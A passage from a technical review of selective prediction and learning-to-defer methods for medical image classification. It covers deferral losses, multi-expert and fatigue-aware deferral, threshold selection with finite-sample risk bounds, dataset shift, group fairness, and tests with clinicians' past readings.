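$$-\log p_y-\mathbb{1}[m=y]\log p_{\text{defer}}$$

The first term is ordinary cross-entropy. The second raises the probability of deferring, but only on images that the reviewer labelled correctly. When the reviewer got an image wrong, training treats "defer" as another wrong class and lowers its probability. Deep Gamblers also adds an output for abstaining, but its reward for abstaining is the same for every image.

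Over many images like one another, the true class is class $k$ with probability $\eta_k$ and the reviewer is right with probability $a$. The average loss is then

$$-\sum_k\eta_k\log p_k-a\log p_{\text{defer}}$$

The weights in this sum add up to $1+a$, and the loss is lowest when the outputs are proportional to the weights:

$$p_k=\frac{\eta_k}{1+a},\qquad p_{\text{defer}}=\frac{a}{1+a}$$

Choosing the largest output therefore applies the optimal rule. For a lesion with a 58% chance of being malignant and a reviewer who is right 75% of the time, the outputs are 0.33 for malignant, 0.24 for benign and 0.43 for deferring, so the system defers. If the reviewer is right only half the time, the outputs are 0.39, 0.28 and 0.33, and the system classifies the lesion as malignant.

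Training the classifier and the deferral rule together can also let the classifier specialise in examples the reviewer gets wrong. In an experiment by Mozannar and Sontag, the classifier could draw only a straight boundary between classes, and the data came from two groups, one of which the simulated reviewer could classify. They set the weight of the loss's first term to zero on examples the reviewer got right, so the classifier did not have to fit them. Over 200 random datasets, team accuracy was on average 6.4 percentage points higher than when the classifier and a model of the reviewer were trained separately. There was no gain with the full weight or half of it.

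The advantage was smaller for deep networks with plenty of data. On CIFAR-10, the simulated reviewers were perfect on some classes and guessed on the rest. The joint method beat separate training by 1.0 point on average. With only 2,000 training images and a reviewer who knew five classes, it reached 70.1% accuracy, compared with 62.3% for separate training. Real reviewers seldom have such sharply divided skills, so the gains may be smaller in a clinic.

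Higher team accuracy doesn't guarantee fairer results. Mozannar and Sontag measured how much more often a system wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English than other tweets. The gap was 0.23 for a classifier alone and 0.03 for a simulated reviewer. When separately trained confidence scores were used to divide the tweets between the classifier and the reviewer, the gap rose to 0.45. Training with the joint loss did not significantly reduce this gap.

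### Estimating the reviewer's accuracy

A clinic may want to know how likely its reviewer is to be right about a particular case. In theory, this probability is $p_{\text{defer}}/(1-p_{\text{defer}})$, where $p_{\text{defer}}$ is the deferral output. But if $p_{\text{defer}}$ is 0.6, the formula gives 1.5, which cannot be a probability. *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (Verma and Nalisnick, 2022) reports values above 1 for 39.4% of the test images in a CIFAR-10 simulation.

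Their alternative replaces the shared softmax with a separate yes-or-no question for each output. Each class output $s_k$ estimates the chance that the image belongs to class $k$, and another output $s_{\text{rev}}$ estimates the chance that the reviewer is right. The loss for an image is

$$-\log s_y-\sum_{k\ne y}\log(1-s_k)-\mathbb{1}[m=y]\log s_{\text{rev}}-\mathbb{1}[m\ne y]\log(1-s_{\text{rev}})$$

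The first two terms raise the true class's output and lower the others. The last two train $s_{\text{rev}}$ to predict whether the reviewer will succeed. The system defers when $s_{\text{rev}}$ is at least as high as the highest class output.

In the same simulation, the estimated reviewer accuracy had a calibration error of 3.0% with separate outputs and 7.6% with the softmax version, after capping the softmax estimates at 1. On skin lesions, Verma and Nalisnick simulated the reviewer with a second network that also saw patient details such as age. The softmax estimates of this reviewer's error were more than three times as far from the truth as those from the separate outputs, by a standard measure of distance between distributions. Team accuracy was similar or better with the separate outputs.

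Calibration matters more here than for the COC curve. A system that compares the model's 0.80 with the reviewer's 0.85 needs both numbers to be on the same scale. An overconfident model will keep cases it should pass to the reviewer, even if it ranks them perfectly.

### What consistency guarantees

Both losses are consistent surrogates for the team's error rate. This means that if training reaches the lowest surrogate loss that any function could achieve, the team's error rate is also as low as possible.

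The consistency guarantee assumes unlimited data and a model that can represent any function. It also gives no reason to prefer joint training, since Mozannar and Sontag point out that separate models of the classes and the reviewer are consistent too, provided that the system compares their estimates.

For limited models, researchers use another property, realizable consistency. If some classifier and deferral rule that the model can represent would together make no mistakes, fully minimising a loss with this property leads to such a pair. *Realizable $H$-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) notes that neither of the two losses has the property, as Mozannar and colleagues had shown in 2023. Their replacement had it, but they could not establish whether it was also consistent in the ordinary sense. According to Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025), the 2024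 paper settled this question with a family of losses that have both properties.

### Choosing among several experts

With several experts, the optimal rule assigns each case to whichever is most likely to be right, the model or one of the experts. The usual training method adds one deferral output per expert to the softmax. *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023) introduced a family of losses for training the classifier and the choice of expert together, with bounds on the team's excess error.

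In *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) argue that the shared softmax causes problems as the number of experts grows. In the simplest extension of Mozannar and Sontag's loss, each correct expert adds a term to the loss. If six of eight experts are right about an image, its gradient is multiplied by seven. Training therefore concentrates on easy images that most experts get right.

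Adding experts also moves the ideal outputs closer together. Suppose the model has a 95% chance of being right about a lesion and each expert has a 75% chance. With one expert, the ideal outputs are 0.54 for the model's label and 0.43 for the expert. With eight identical experts, they are 0.136 for the model's label and 0.107 for each expert. The system should still use the model's label, but a small error in the outputs can now make it defer instead.

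One proposed remedy rewards only the correct expert with the highest current score. This lowers the scores of the other correct experts, including specialists whom the system should use for rare cases. In a simulation by Montreuil and colleagues, a system trained this way never chose the specialist in cases that both the specialist and another expert got right. Their method chose the specialist in 99.4% of those cases.

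That method gives the classes an ordinary softmax and each expert a separate output $u_j$, which estimates the expert's chance of being right. With $J$ experts, the loss is

$$-\log p_y-\frac{\lambda}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\Big(t_j\log u_j+(1-t_j)\log(1-u_j)\Big)$$

where $t_j$ is 1 if expert $j$ is right and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the expert terms. An expert's answers affect only that expert's output directly, although the outputs can share earlier layers of the network.

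Montreuil and colleagues compared several losses on CIFAR-10 with groups of simulated experts who had largely the same knowledge:

| Training method | Team accuracy, 8 experts | 16 experts | 32 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate estimate for each expert | 91.8% | 91.9% | 91.9% |
| Classifier without experts | 91.0% | 91.1% | 90.8% |
| Reward for one correct expert | 85.8% | 86.0% | 85.9% |
| Expert estimates that depend on class scores | 86.0% | 82.7% | 78.3% |
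| Loss of Mao, Mohri and Zhong | 70.3% | 70.3% | 70.3% |

The last loss comes from the 2025 paper by Mao, Mohri and Zhong, who proved that it has both kinds of consistency for several experts. It equals 1 minus the total probability on the true class and the correct experts. Despite this proof, the classifier trained with it in this test was right on only a tenth of the images, no better than guessing among ten classes. A network can quickly lower this loss by relying on experts who are usually right, after which learning the classes lowers it little further.

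Separate estimates also gave the highest team accuracy with real annotators' labels from CIFAR-10H. Deferral itself added only about one percentage point in the table above. On a dataset of forest types, with five other models as experts, the team was 93.4% accurate, but its classifier was 94.1% accurate. If the classifier's figure covers all the cases, as the CIFAR-10 results suggest, deferring made the team slightly worse.

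The 2026 method is close to the separate training that Mozannar and Sontag criticised in 2020. The two findings are compatible because a small model gains from ignoring cases the reviewer can handle, while a large network can learn the whole task and mainly needs protection from interference during training.

### Reviewers whose accuracy changes

All these losses assume that a reviewer's accuracy stays constant throughout the day. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Their specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues also found nine CIFAR-10H annotators who passed the attention checks but whose accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of their sessions.

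Their system adds memory to the deferral rule. For each new image, a recurrent network receives the image's features and whether the reviewer's last checked answer was right. The optimal rule is the same as before, except that the reviewer's chance of being right varies over time. In tests on photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech, the system outperformed ordinary learning to defer. The reviewers were simulated, though some followed the accuracy curves of real annotators.

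A system in use can observe the reviewer's accuracy only on cases it defers, and only if someone later establishes the right answer. If it stops deferring to a tired radiologist, it gets no new evidence when the radiologist recovers. Mou and colleagues keep the last observed result until a new one arrives, so a clinic would probably need to send the radiologist occasional test cases.

In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) model the reviewer's fatigue as a result of the cases referred to them. In one of their simulated curves, accuracy starts at 90%, rises to 100% as the reviewer warms up, and then declines towards 70%. Because deferring a case now can make the reviewer less accurate later, the case-by-case rule is no longer optimal. If the reviewer is only slightly better than the model on the current case, it may be better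 to let the model decide and save the reviewer for a harder one. They therefore use reinforcement learning to maximise accuracy over a whole session. They report higher accuracy than earlier methods at the same coverage, again with simulated reviewers.

The available experts may also change over time. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this setting that learns while in use, with feedback only on whether the chosen label or expert was right. Under certain assumptions, its total loss over $T$ cases exceeds that of the best fixed strategy by an amount that grows no faster than $T^{2/3}$. The bound on the average excess per case therefore halves with every eightfold increase in cases.

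The method sometimes picks at random among all class labels and available experts, to learn about options it currently rates lower. Under the schedule in the general proof, it picks at random 10% of the time around the thousandth case and 1% of the time around the millionth. A clinic couldn't give patients random diagnoses, so the method suits tasks where a single mistake does little harm.

### Limits on workload

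A clinic can limit a single reviewer's workload by deferring only the cases where the reviewer's advantage over the model is greatest. Zhang and colleagues instead build the limits into training by setting a lower and an upper bound on the share of cases deferred, such as 55% and 65% for a coverage of about 40%. Training increases a penalty on deferral when the system defers too many cases, and a penalty on keeping cases when it defers too few.

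When each expert can review only a limited number of cases, the choice of who reviews one case affects who can review the others. Suppose two dermatologists have time for one lesion each. The first has a 95% chance of labeling lesion 1 correctly and a 90% chance for lesion 2. The second is worse at both, with chances of 94% and 60%. Assigning lesion 1 to the first dermatologist and lesion 2 to the second gives 1.55 correct labels on average, while the reverse gives 1.84.

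According to *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) optimises assignments under a workload limit for each expert, using estimates of the experts' errors from past data. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) learns the experts' abilities during use, while keeping each expert within a long-run workload limit. Each expert needs a separate limit because, with only a limit on total spending, the system could still send every case to one cheap and accurate expert.

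Even a workload that is manageable on average can cause delays when many cases arrive together. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* models the deferred cases as a queue, with a penalty for keeping cases waiting. A case worth deferring when the queue is short may therefore not be worth deferring when it is long. The system also learns the right label only after the expert has reviewed the case.

### What reviewers have to provide

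Unlike the AUCOC loss, learning to defer requires the reviewer's own answers, separate from the true labels. In many datasets the reviewer's answer is the label, so the reviewer appears to be right every time. Without a penalty for deferring, the optimal rule is then to defer every case.

| Approach | Data needed in addition to labelled images |
|---|---|
| Confidence ranking, with or without the AUCOC loss | None |
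| Threshold based on the reviewer's average accuracy | The reviewer's answers on a sample of images |
| Learning to defer to one reviewer | The reviewer's answers on the training images, or on enough of them to predict the rest |
| Learning to defer to several experts | Answers from each expert |
| Deferral that allows for changing accuracy | Answers in the order the reviewer gave them, or a model of fatigue |

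Estimating a reviewer's average accuracy takes far fewer answers than estimating how their accuracy varies between cases. If a dermatologist labels 400 lesions and gets 85% right, the margin of error is about 3.5 percentage points. If those lesions are split into 20 types with 20 examples each, the margin for a single type is about 16 points, which is too wide to show whether the dermatologist or the model is more accurate on that type. Past referrals are an incomplete source of answers because they include only cases where the old system had low confidence.

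Mozannar and Sontag tested a way to train with fewer labels from annotators. They had annotators' labels for 5,000 CIFAR-10 images but none for the 50,000 images in the training set. They trained a model on the 5,000 to predict when an annotator would be wrong, and used its predictions to fill in the missing labels. Team accuracy was 96.3%, compared with 95.1% for a system that used separately trained confidence scores. But the first system deferred 48% of the images and the second only 21%, so much of the improvement may have come from extra human work. Dang and colleagues note that Hemmer and colleagues also developed a method in 2023 that needs fewer expert labels.

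These experiments do not include the AUCOC loss, so they don't show how much accuracy a clinic loses by ignoring differences between cases. A developer could also combine the two approaches by adding the AUCOC loss to the classifier's separate cross-entropy term in the method of Montreuil and colleagues. This would not change how the deferral rule uses the estimates. However, the AUCOC loss can worsen calibration, so the developer might need to recalibrate the classifier before the system compares the classifier's confidence with the reviewer's estimated accuracy.

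## Setting the threshold and testing the system with reviewers

After training a network, a clinic needs fresh labelled cases to choose the threshold. Networks tend to be more confident and more accurate on images they have learned from, so a threshold chosen on training images would let through more errors than the clinic expects. The clinic also needs a separate test set, because the threshold that performs best on one sample does so partly by luck. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* keeps these sets separate. In each of five rounds, the researchers split 5,000 images into 3,000 for training, 400 for deciding when to stop training, 200 for calibration, 400 for choosing thresholds and 1,000 for the final test.

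### Choosing the threshold

Suppose the skin clinic has 1,000 new labelled lesions. As before, a threshold of 0.80 defers 200 of them and leaves 40 errors among the other 800. Raising the threshold to 0.90 defers 400 and leaves 12 errors among the other 600.

A clinic with an accuracy target takes the lowest threshold that meets it. If the limit on selective risk is 2%, that is 0.90.

A clinic with a review budget instead sorts the cases by confidence and sets the threshold so that the target share falls below it. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) calls this step coverage calibration. It requires the model's confidences on held-out cases, but no labels. With 1,000 held-out cases and a target deferral rate of 20%, the true rate will usually be within 2.5 percentage points of the target. Daily rates vary more. With 100 patients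 a day, the dermatologist can expect 12 to 28 referrals.

A clinic that can put a price on reviews and errors can add up the total cost at each threshold. The totals here count errors first, then reviews, in units of the cost of one error. If a review costs a tenth as much as an error, the total is 40 + 20 = 60 at a threshold of 0.80 and 12 + 40 = 52 at 0.90, so 0.90 is better. If a review costs a fifth as much, the totals are 80 and 92, so 0.80 is better. The two thresholds cost the same when a review costs 0.14 times as much as an error, because the 200 extra reviews at 0.90 prevent 28 errors. Chow's rule gives the threshold directly from the costs, but only if the confidences are calibrated, while adding up costs on held-out cases works even if they aren't. These totals are correct only if the dermatologist corrects every error. Otherwise, the clinic should add the dermatologist's mistakes,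 as in the formula for team accuracy.

In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) used a model that scored wildlife photographs from 0 to 1 for whether an animal was present, and deferred every photograph whose score fell in a middle interval. They tried all pairs of end points on a grid and kept the pair with the highest team accuracy among those within a deferral budget. Volunteers' earlier labels served as the human answers. They chose a deferral rate of about 1%. In a test set of about 150,000 photographs, the system deferred 1,297. The model was right on 57.7% of those and on 97.8% of the rest.

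Bondi and colleagues estimated that deferral would cut monthly review time from 302 hours to about three. They appear to have calculated the 302 hours by allowing ten seconds for every photograph, although they also say that easy ones take one second. If easy photographs take one second, reviewing everything would take about 33 hours, so deferral would save closer to 90% of the time than 99%.

### How few errors an estimate can rest on

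The clinic's measured risk of 2% at the 0.90 threshold comes from only 12 errors in 600 cases. The exact 95% confidence interval runs from 1.0% to 3.5%, so the true risk could be almost twice the target. A stricter threshold might leave one error among 200 accepted cases. The measured risk would then be 0.5%, but the interval would run from 0.01% to 2.8%.

The precision of the risk estimate depends mainly on the number of errors in the sample. With about 100 errors, the margin is roughly a fifth of the estimate in either direction. At a risk of 2% and a coverage of 60%, finding 100 errors would take more than 8,000 labelled cases. Even if the model makes no errors, a clinic needs 299 accepted cases to show with 95% confidence that the risk is below 1%.

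Published results can rest on much less evidence. When the thyroid researchers applied their system to images from another dataset, it advised against a biopsy for six nodules, all of them benign. The observed accuracy of 100% is compatible with a true accuracy as low as 54%, and the researchers call the estimate imprecise.

Small samples also make the threshold unstable. The thyroid system recommends a biopsy if the estimated probability of cancer is above an upper threshold, advises against one if it is below a lower threshold, and otherwise sends the scan to a radiologist. It also sends the scan to a radiologist if the five networks in its ensemble disagree too much. In each of the five rounds, the researchers used 400 images to choose the thresholds. The lower threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.38 and the upper one from 0.55 to 0.92. The share of test images sent to radiologists ranged from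 22.9% to 39.3%, although all five rounds used the same targets and images from the same source.

*Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* shows why the final test set has to be separate. The study used 917 images of single cells, 675 of them abnormal. An ensemble of two networks made no errors among its most confident 72.8% of predictions, compared with 18.3% for the better single network. But the researchers found these cutoffs by locating the first error in the test predictions. A threshold set there is certain to look perfect on the same images, so the result does not show how it would perform on new ones. They also warn against treating it as a validated threshold.

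### What a formal guarantee adds

Geifman and El-Yaniv turned the choice of threshold into a procedure with a stated chance of failure. If the model gets $k$ of $m$ accepted cases wrong, their upper bound on the true risk is the value $b$ that solves

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{m}{j}b^j(1-b)^{m-j}=\delta$$

The left side is the probability of seeing $k$ errors or fewer if the true risk is $b$. With $\delta=0.05$, if the true risk were above $b$, we would see $k$ or fewer errors less than 5% of the time.

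This bound holds for one threshold fixed in advance. A clinic that tries several has more chances to be misled by a lucky sample, so each trial needs a smaller $\delta$. Geifman and El-Yaniv limit the number of trials with a binary search. It starts in the middle of the ranking, accepts more cases if the bound is below the limit and fewer if it is above, and halves the remaining range each time. For 1,000 cases this takes ten steps, and each gets a tenth of $\delta$. The clinic's two thresholds then have these bounds at 95% confidence:

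| Threshold | Errors among accepted cases | Measured risk | Bound, one threshold fixed in advance | Bound, allowing for ten trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 40 of 800 | 5.0% | 6.5% | 7.3% |
| 0.90 | 12 of 600 | 2.0% | 3.2% | 4.0% |

A clinic that wants a guaranteed risk below 5% could use the 0.90 threshold but not the 0.80 one, even though the measured risk at 0.80 is exactly 5%.

The guarantee holds for any classifier and any confidence score, but if the score ranks cases poorly, the procedure accepts fewer of them. A training method such as the AUCOC loss can therefore increase the coverage a clinic gets at a guaranteed risk, although the guarantee itself depends only on the labelled sample.

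The bounds that Geifman and El-Yaniv published are tighter than their formula allows. In one CIFAR-10 example, the network got about 31 of 3,911 accepted images wrong. They list an upper bound of 0.99% on the error rate at 99.9% confidence, but the formula gives about 1.5%. If the true error rate were 0.99%, a sample this size would have 31 or fewer errors about one time in eight, not the one time in a thousand that 99.9% confidence implies. The method is still usable, but a developer should recompute the bound.

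A system with only a limit on risk can also end up answering very few questions, as in the MedQA test, where a language model met its accuracy target while answering 3% of them. Yu and Liu (2026), in *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*, add a minimum acceptance rate, or coverage. Their procedure either returns a threshold or reports that none qualifies. With probability at least $1-\delta$, any threshold it returns has a risk no higher than $\alpha$ and an acceptance rate no lower than the minimum. The procedure also gives a lower bound on utility, meaning the value of the accepted answers minus a fixed penalty for each abstention.

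Selective risk is awkward to bound because it is a ratio, and both the errors and the accepted cases vary from sample to sample. Yu and Liu avoid dividing by using the fact that the risk is at most $\alpha$ exactly when

$$E[A(L-\alpha)]\le 0$$

where $A$ is 1 for an accepted case and 0 for a deferred one, and $L$ is the loss. With $\alpha=0.05$, each accepted error adds 0.95, each accepted right answer subtracts 0.05, and a deferred case adds nothing. One error therefore needs 19 right answers to balance it. The procedure requires the average to be below zero by a safety margin, which shrinks as the sample grows and is smaller when the values vary less.

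This certificate can require more data than the simpler bound. With ten candidate thresholds and a 5% risk limit, the clinic's 0.90 threshold fails the test on 1,000 lesions. It would need at least 2,600 to pass at the same rates of acceptance and error. This is partly because the formula also covers partial losses, such as the share of wrongly labelled pixels in an image, whereas Geifman and El-Yaniv's bound is designed for answers that are either right or wrong.

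Yu and Liu's method needs far more labelled data when the minimum acceptance rate is low. With a minimum of 1% and 35 candidate settings, it needs about 32,000 labelled cases. In one set of simulations, only 150 of 480 runs produced a certificate, and none of those 150 violated its certificate. On a set of photographs where a network labelled every pixel, the method certified an acceptance rate 22 percentage points higher than an older method did. The older method did better on a second, smaller set.

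### When new cases differ from the old ones

Both guarantees assume that the labelled sample and the future cases are independent draws from the same population. Several images of one patient are not independent, since a network that misclassifies one may misclassify the others. The thyroid images have no patient identifiers, so the researchers could not rule out that the same patient appeared in both the training and test data.

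A change in the population does more damage. The thyroid researchers developed their system on the TN5000 dataset, then trained a final ensemble on it and fixed every threshold. They applied this ensemble unchanged to 614 images from another dataset, TN3K. The next table compares the results on the two datasets at the same setting.

| | TN5000 | TN3K |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant nodules | 71.5% | 38.4% |
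| Sent to a radiologist | 31.1% | 63.0% |
| Errors among accepted cases | 162 of 3,443 (4.7%) | 83 of 227 (36.6%) |
| Error rate without deferral | 11.2% | 33.2% |

On TN5000, deferral cut the error rate by more than half. On TN3K, the system deferred twice the share of images, but the error rate on the rest was no lower than without deferral. In all 83 errors, the system recommended a biopsy for a benign nodule. A stricter setting, chosen by the researchers in advance for this test, sent 83.7% of the images to a radiologist and still got 22 of the other 100 wrong.

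The different share of cancers in the two datasets explains some of this. On TN5000, the system recommended a biopsy for 80% of malignant nodules and 10% of benign ones, and 95% of its recommendations were for malignant nodules. If the first two rates had been the same on TN3K, the third would have been about 83% because of TN3K's different share of cancers. It was actually 62%, so the system must also have handled the TN3K images less well. The datasets came from different sources, and the researchers cropped the nodules differently in each.

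In a population with few cancers, the change in prevalence alone would make the threshold unsuitable. If 50 of 1,000 nodules were malignant, the same rates would lead to biopsies for about 40 malignant nodules and 99 benign ones. The Pap smear study has a similar limitation, because nearly three quarters of its cells were abnormal, whereas most samples in a screening programme are normal. The study also did not test its networks on a second dataset.

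A clinic can watch for such changes by tracking the deferral rate, which requires no labels. A jump from 31% to 63% would be obvious within days. But a model can also be confidently wrong on unfamiliar images, which leaves the deferral rate unchanged. Reviewers see only the deferred cases, so their corrections don't directly measure errors among the accepted ones. The clinic also needs people to check a random sample of accepted cases. In a sample of 300, a selective risk of 2% would produce about six errors and a risk of 5% about 15.

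Before using a system at a new site, the clinic should choose the threshold again on local cases. The thyroid researchers recommend this, along with local recalibration.

### Errors by class and patient group

An acceptable overall risk can hide a high risk for some patients. Consider 1,000 hypothetical patients, 900 with light skin and 100 with dark skin:

| Patients | Error rate without deferral | Cases kept | Errors among kept cases |
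|---|---|---|---|
| Light skin (900) | 10% | 700 | 21 (3%) |
| Dark skin (100) | 20% | 60 | 15 (25%) |
| All (1,000) | 11% | 760 | 36 (4.7%) |

Deferral more than halves the overall error rate, but the rate for dark-skinned patients rises from 20% to 25%. This happens if the model's wrong answers for these patients have high confidence scores, so that the threshold removes more right answers than wrong ones. Lenders and colleagues cite a finding by Jones and colleagues that abstention can improve overall accuracy while making results worse for some demographic groups.

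Error rates are also hard to measure in small groups. With 15 errors in 60 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from about 15% to 38%. A clinic that wants a reliable estimate has to collect extra labelled cases from such groups, because a random sample of patients will contain too few.

Lenders and colleagues propose deferring some predictions because they may be unfair, even if the model is confident. Their method looks for rules that treat similar people differently. In their example, a model predicts a low income for 90% of Black people with a master's degree but only 40% of others with that degree. When a new prediction falls under such a rule, the method compares it with the outcomes of similar people in different groups. It passes confident but suspect predictions to a reviewer, with the reason. If a suspect prediction is also uncertain, the method reverses it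 without review, which is harder to justify in a decision about a person.

Error rates can also differ by class. In the Pap smear study, the ensemble made 25 errors when it classified every cell, compared with 31 for the better single network, and its AURC was about half that of the single network. But the ensemble missed 14 abnormal cells, while the single network missed 10. A missed abnormality harms a patient more than a false alarm, so a clinic might prefer the network with the worse AURC. The thyroid system sets separate accuracy targets for its two recommendations, which is one way to control both kinds of error.

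### Tests with doctors' past readings

Most experiments on learning to defer simulate the reviewer, so they test the algorithm under assumed patterns of human error. Studies that use doctors' past readings test it with real mistakes instead, but those doctors gave their answers without knowing that a program would defer some of the cases.

In *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation* (from the 2024 medical-imaging conference MICCAI), Konuk, Welch and colleagues used ultrasound images of ovarian tumours from 3,652 patients at 20 centres. Sixty-six doctors had read the examinations, with about 14 readings per examination, and tissue tests gave the true diagnosis. Konuk and colleagues calculated the joint error rate, which is 1 minus team accuracy, at each coverage.

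The resulting curves peaked in the middle, and sending more cases to doctors past that point made the results worse. At its peak, every combination of model and doctors did better than either alone. On images from types of ultrasound machine absent from the training data, the joint system improved the F1 score, which combines missed cancers and false alarms, by about 4% over both the doctors and the model, while using 75% less of the doctors' time.

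The best coverage varied a lot between models. One model with temperature scaling did best at 95% coverage, and a group of jointly trained networks did best at 60%. Konuk and colleagues appear to have read these values from the test results. The main test set had only 278 patients, so at 95% coverage the doctors' contribution comes from about 14 patients. The systems needed more help from doctors on images from unfamiliar hospitals, and Konuk and colleagues warn that a threshold chosen on familiar data may not carry over.

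In their results, a lower AURC did not reliably produce a better team. An ensemble had a lower AURC than an ordinary network trained with cross-entropy (0.068 against 0.079), but the joint F1 score, averaged over coverages from 50% to 100%, was 0.78 with the ensemble and 0.79 with the ordinary network. At unfamiliar hospitals the ensemble did better, at 0.76 against 0.74. A better ranking may add little when doctors already correct the errors it would send them.

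*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens et al., 2022) tests a system called CoDoC on breast-cancer and tuberculosis screening. CoDoC works with a diagnostic program that the hospital can't retrain. For each past case, the developers need only the program's confidence score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis.

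Searching directly for CoDoC's best thresholds gave unstable results, because several choices can fit a small sample equally well. The data for fitting the UK breast-screening rule had 12,169 cases but only 243 cancers. CoDoC therefore smooths the data with kernel density estimation, the same technique as in the AUCOC loss. For people with and without the disease, it estimates how often each confidence score occurs when the clinician is right and when the clinician is wrong. It then defers to the clinician at the scores where the clinician has the advantage, given a setting for how much missed cancers matter relative to false alarms.

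The UK test covered 25,856 women, 414 of whom had a confirmed cancer within 39 months. In the UK, two radiologists read each mammogram, and a third may settle disagreements. The table compares the sensitivity (the share of cancers found) and specificity of this procedure with those of three versions of CoDoC.

| System | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Double reading without AI | 67.6% | 96.1% |
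| CoDoC deferring to double reading, set for sensitivity | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC deferring to double reading, set for specificity | 68.3% | 96.9% |
| CoDoC deferring to one reader, set for specificity | 64.4% | 96.5% |

When set for specificity with double reading, CoDoC found slightly more cancers with fewer false alarms and reduced the radiologists' workload by 66%. Dvijotham and colleagues report a 25% reduction in false alarms, although the table's figures work out to about 21%.

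The other two versions trade missed cancers against false alarms. Dvijotham and colleagues counted a result as no worse if they could rule out a fall of more than five percentage points, which is a wide margin for screening. The version set for sensitivity found about 14 more of the 414 cancers but raised about 250 more false alarms. The single-reader version, which Dvijotham and colleagues describe as more accurate than double reading, used only 15% of one reader's time. It raised about 100 fewer false alarms but missed about 13 more cancers.

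For tuberculosis, CoDoC improved specificity with three of five commercial programs. Dvijotham and colleagues showed that no deferral rule based on confidence scores could have produced a significant improvement with the other two. In such cases a better threshold can't help, and the hospital needs a different program or different information about each case.

These tests all replayed old decisions. Google DeepMind (2023) wrote that the CoDoC research used a "hypothetical medical setting". A radiologist who sees only difficult mammograms, with more cancers among them than usual, might read them differently.

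### What to tell the reviewer

Bondi and colleagues tested whether people answer differently when they know that a model has deferred. They recruited 198 people online and asked each of them to judge whether an animal was present in each of 80 wildlife photographs that the model had deferred. For each photograph, participants saw the model's prediction, a notice that the model had deferred, both, or neither. The accuracies marked "about" are calculated from the published averages.

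| | No deferral notice | Deferral notice |
|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 58.4% | 61.9% |
| Prediction shown | about 56% | about 59% |

The notice improved accuracy by about three percentage points, and the prediction reduced it by more than two. Bondi and colleagues suggest that people concentrated harder when they knew a photograph was difficult, but they did not measure how long people took.

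The prediction did harm because people and the model tended to make mistakes on the same photographs. The researchers had selected the photographs so that the model was right on half. On that half, most participants already agreed with the model, and seeing its prediction without the notice raised their accuracy by only 5.1 points. On the other half, seeing the prediction lowered their accuracy by 8.7 points, to 41.9%, which is worse than guessing. People followed the model more often when they were unsure of their own answer.

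As with CIFAR-10H, people did worse on the deferred cases, but here the drop was far larger. When Bondi and colleagues chose the deferral rule, individual volunteers' past labels were 96.1% accurate. In the experiment, people were right on only about 60% of the deferred photographs. Inexperience may explain part of the gap, since the participants had seen only a short introduction and some practice examples.

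A clinic could reasonably tell reviewers that the model has deferred and hide its prediction until they have given their own answer. The evidence comes from one task with mostly untrained people. Two experts who took the same test also did better with the notice, but the other effects differed, and Bondi and colleagues do not expect the exact pattern to hold for other tasks. The effect of the notice might also fade in a clinic, once reviewers see it on every case.

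The thyroid researchers worked from stored images, so they couldn't measure how deferral affects delays, biopsies or patients' health. Only live use can show those effects. A cautious clinic could first run the program in the background while doctors read every case as usual, to measure the local deferral rate and selective risk without affecting any patient. The clinic could then let the program decide a small share of cases, starting with its most confident predictions, while doctors still check a random sample of those cases.
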